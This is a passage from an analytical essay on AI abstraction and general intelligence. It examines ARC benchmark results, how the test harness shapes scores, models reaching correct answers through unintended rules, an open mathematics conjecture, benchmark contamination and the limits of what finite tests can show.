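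This position does not count against AGI as most people define it. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. Roli and colleagues also think that each use of an object involves its own abstraction, but they infer that no program could keep finding new ones.

Hutter and Hassabis instead think generality lies in the learner, because a single learning procedure could find whichever abstraction a problem needs. Their view is closer to LeCun's than it looks, because a system with a stock of local abstractions still has to choose among them when it meets an unfamiliar problem, and make a new one if none fits. LeCun mentions this difficulty only in passing, saying that deciding which level to use for a problem "is a different story". The second premise is therefore plausible if "abstraction across problems" can mean a shared ability to learn,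 but nobody has shown that broad competence requires a single representation of everything.

A small set of abstractions can also cover many problems, because abstractions combine. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates grid puzzles from three kinds of component: a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action such as recolouring or moving the selected objects. Twenty components of each kind would give up to 8,000 combinations, so a solver that had learned all sixty could handle thousands of new puzzles.

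LeCun predicts that language models will not cope with this kind of novelty. He argues that developers can train them on common questions but not on all of the infinitely many others, so a model that seemed brilliant may turn out not to know something basic. Testing this prediction requires problems that were not in the training data.

### What an ARC task measures

Chollet designed ARC to make stored answers useless. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples and apply to a new grid. Moskvichev and colleagues (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, note that the tasks require only basic knowledge but very flexible use of it. Even deciding which cells form an object can depend on the context.

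Moskvichev and colleagues created an easier collection, ConceptARC, in which each task centres on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". In one of its tasks, the answer is a single cell with the colour in the middle of the input. Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour. A small task of this kind might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
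| Demonstration | 2 2 5 2 2 | 5 |
| Demonstration | 1 4 8 | 4 |
| Test | 9 3 6 | ? |

The intended answer is 3, the digit in the middle. In the real task, Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, produced a different rule, which finds the digits that appear least often and returns the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. This rule also fits both demonstrations here. In the first row, only 5 appears once. In the second, every digit appears once, and 4 is the second smallest. But the rule gives 6 for the test. If the test row were 3 6 9, both rules would give 6, so the score would not show which one the solver had used.

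Both rules are abstractions, since each applies to an unlimited number of rows. But the digits are arbitrary codes for colours, so "the second smallest colour" means nothing to someone looking at the coloured cells. An ARC task therefore tests both whether a solver can find a rule that fits and whether it prefers the kinds of rule that people prefer.

### Rising scores on the puzzles

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private test tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The record in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, set by a method that trains a neural network further during the test. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another set of tasks at its high-effort setting. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

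In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection of tasks. Its rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the original. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%.

The foundation does not think such scores reflect only an ability to handle new problems. It explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The model would then hardly need to adapt to the test puzzles, because it would have trained on very similar ones. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used ARC's digit-to-colour code in its reasoning,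 although its instructions had not mentioned ARC or explained the code.

A simple experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, suggests the same. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" but left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They call the experiment preliminary, and part of the fall may be due to difficulty reading rows of punctuation. Still, GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on the original tasks, so its skill did not depend entirely on the familiar digits.

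Training on puzzles could never cover more than a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>900</sup> possible grids, so a high score still requires abstraction. But a model might have learned to solve ARC puzzles in general without getting better at any other kind of problem.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues also tested whether models solve ConceptARC tasks in the way the designers intended. They gave 480 tasks to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or incorrect. For comparison, they used people's answers from an earlier study.

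When o3 received the grids as digits and could run small programs, it solved 75.6% of the tasks, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of its correct grids (roughly 98 of 363) came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The models' rules often mentioned cells, rows and numbers, while people's more often mentioned objects and shapes.

A model might not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that over 90% of the grids they examined matched the stated rule. The comparison with people is less secure, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw coloured pictures, and Beger and colleagues accept that people shown digits might have taken similar shortcuts.

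With pictures, the models had the opposite problem. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but completed only 29.2% of the grids correctly, so it had often recognized the abstraction and failed to apply it. A score based only on finished grids can therefore underestimate a model's ability to abstract as well as overestimate it.

An unintended rule may happen to work on one test grid and fail on others, so Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids for each task. They created 1,600 new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and checked by hand that each rule was clear from three demonstrations. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate openly available model they tested, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

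If the model had a 63% chance of completing each grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of tasks. It did so in 23%, which suggests that it found a reliable rule for a substantial minority of them. Some of its failures may be slips, because a solver that had the right rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten only 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues compared models only with each other, so we don't know how many people would get all ten right.

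They also looked inside Qwen3.5-27B for signs of abstraction across tasks. After the model had read a task's demonstrations, they recorded the numbers that represented the task inside the network. They then compared one task's numbers with those of a second task that required the same action, such as recolouring, and a third that required a different action. By chance, the first task would be closer to the second than to the third half the time. In the part of the network where the effect was strongest, this happened 73.4% of the time, and 71.6% of the time when the second and third tasks looked similar.

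The model therefore represents something that different puzzles have in common, although nobody gave it the list of actions. It groups tasks less strongly by concepts such as "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles. To show that, they would have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the answers changed accordingly.

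Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles. It fully solved 2% of the tasks when given three demonstrations of each, and 58% when given 24, which was better than any of the large models had done with three. By Chollet's definition, a system that needs eight times as many examples to reach the same level of skill is less intelligent.

### New games without instructions

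For ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers also needed a way to decide whether two games were really different, a difficulty that also arises in counting human problems. As a practical test, they checked whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 1,000 lines of code, for example, a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too alike. Defenders of the first premise could use a similar standard, which would count all of a thermostat's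 afternoons as one problem because one short program handles them all.

*Schema* (2026), which describes a system for learning how such games work, reports that the test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the foundation uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. A player's score depends on how many levels they finish, with later levels counting for more, and on how many actions they take compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

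People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

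### Why the two harnesses gave different scores

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the history when it grew too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move, because the harness discarded its reasoning and eventually removed the oldest moves from view. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

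Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that using the same standard harness for every company keeps the comparison fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. However, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions for people, since human players do not forget their reasoning after every move. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, but 99.9% may be a better measure of what GPT-6 Astra can learn.

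Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, has since claimed a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. If this self-reported figure is correct, the official scores understated what more than one company's models could do.

GPT-6 Astra's notes are better evidence of abstraction than its score. Each frame of a game has 4,096 coloured cells, but the model reduced this to a short code for the positions of the important objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned actions. It invented this notation while playing games whose rules nobody had explained. That is strong evidence against the claim that programs can only apply abstractions that a programmer supplied, though the model may have borrowed the idea of such a notation from human writing.

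GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels. This comparison does not include the computing the model did between moves. The model's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

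ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed goals and always respond to an action the same way, so they are not open-ended like the real world. They also come from a single studio, whose public games give developers examples to imitate. Neither score shows whether the rapid improvement came from better learning in general or from practice on similar games.

### An open problem in mathematics

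Some problems in research mathematics have no known answers, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. A cycle is a route that returns to its starting point without passing through any other point twice. According to the conjecture, if no line is the only connection between two parts of a network, some collection of cycles uses every line exactly twice.

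Four points, each joined to the other three, give a simple example. They form six lines and four triangles, and each line belongs to exactly two of the triangles, so the triangles are the required collection. In any suitable network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, the outlines of the regions also form such a collection. The hard cases are networks that cannot be drawn this way, because they have no obvious regions.

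OpenAI mentions the result in one sentence that does not describe the proof, so its claim alone cannot show whether the model formed a new concept or combined known ones. The proof might not settle this either. Mathematicians define each new concept in terms they already have, so they can always replace it with its definition. For example, "prime" becomes "whole number greater than 1 divisible only by 1 and itself". After enough replacements, every proof contains only old concepts, including the most original human proofs.

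New concepts still matter because they make definitions and proofs much shorter. Suppose someone introduces twenty concepts, and each definition after the first uses the previous concept twice. Writing out the last concept in the original terms would take 2<sup>19</sup>, or more than half a million, copies of the first definition. Nobody could find or follow a proof of that length. A new concept is a combination of old ones that someone has found worth naming, so forming concepts and combining them are not alternatives.

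Mathematicians could test whether a model had found such a concept by seeing whether its definitions helped them with other problems. A solved conjecture is weaker evidence, because an ingenious combination of existing methods might be enough to solve it. The same applies to a high score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%. The examiners check only the final answers, which can be reached without any idea that is useful elsewhere.

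Mathematics also suits machines better than much of life does. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed where they already know the subject well and their answers can be checked exactly. A computer can check a fully formal proof line by line, but there is no such check on whether an architect has designed the right house. Success in mathematics therefore may not carry over to problems with unclear goals.

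### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Landgrebe and Smith deny that high test scores show general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they focus on contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that AI companies used in advertising their models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its researchers found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

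The same researchers examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith count both findings against the benchmark, but memorized solutions make models look more capable than they are, while faulty tests make them look less capable.

A later version of the benchmark used software that was not publicly available. Leading models initially scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the old version. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

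They trace these failures to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Researchers found an example on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests twenty equally good versions, and chance typically shifts each score by about ten points, the highest score will on average be almost nineteen points too high.

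Landgrebe and Smith add that a high score on a fixed benchmark cannot show that a model will cope when conditions change. They do not claim that flawed benchmarks prove AGI impossible, because their thesis covers every machine anyone could ever build, while an audit finds faults in particular tests. They accept that models still make measurable, though smaller, gains on tests designed to resist contamination.

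Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests if examiners keep renewing them with material that was absent from the training data. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this prediction, since its designers tried to make every game new and kept most of them unpublished. The best score in the standard harness still rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games with fixed rules are nothing like the changing world they have in mind. They would then need to describe a test that a machine could in principle pass, and that would count against their view if it did.

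### What a finite test can show

A random sample can test a system even when the range of problems is unbounded. If a system solves all 55 games in a random sample of the games a studio could produce, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 5.3% of the studio's games, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than one chance in twenty of solving all 55. The calculation is the same whether the studio could produce a million games or infinitely many.

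Nobody can draw a random sample from all the problems that people will ever face. A sample of last year's problems leaves out any kind that first appears next year. The 95% figure covers only games made in the same way by the same studio, not tasks such as mending a roof or settling a quarrel.

A finite test can rule out a lookup table. If examiners choose the questions at random from 10<sup>900</sup> possible grids after the designers have finished the machine, a table with a billion entries will almost certainly contain none of them. A machine that reliably gives the right answers must be using some regularity. The test cannot show which one, because different rules can agree on every question in the test. More questions narrow the possibilities, and Mondorf and colleagues' ten grids exposed failures that a single grid would have missed.

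A single clear success refutes the claim that no program can do a task, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Failures cannot prove that claim, however many there are, because the next program might succeed. A long run of successes also does not prove that a machine can handle every problem that people can.

The evidence about people is also finite, so concluding that their range is unbounded is an extrapolation. Their record is impressive because it includes law, farming, music and calculus, and because nobody set most of those problems as a test. Anyone who accepts the extrapolation for people would have to accept it for a machine with an equally varied record, unless they had an independent reason to think the machine's successes would stop.
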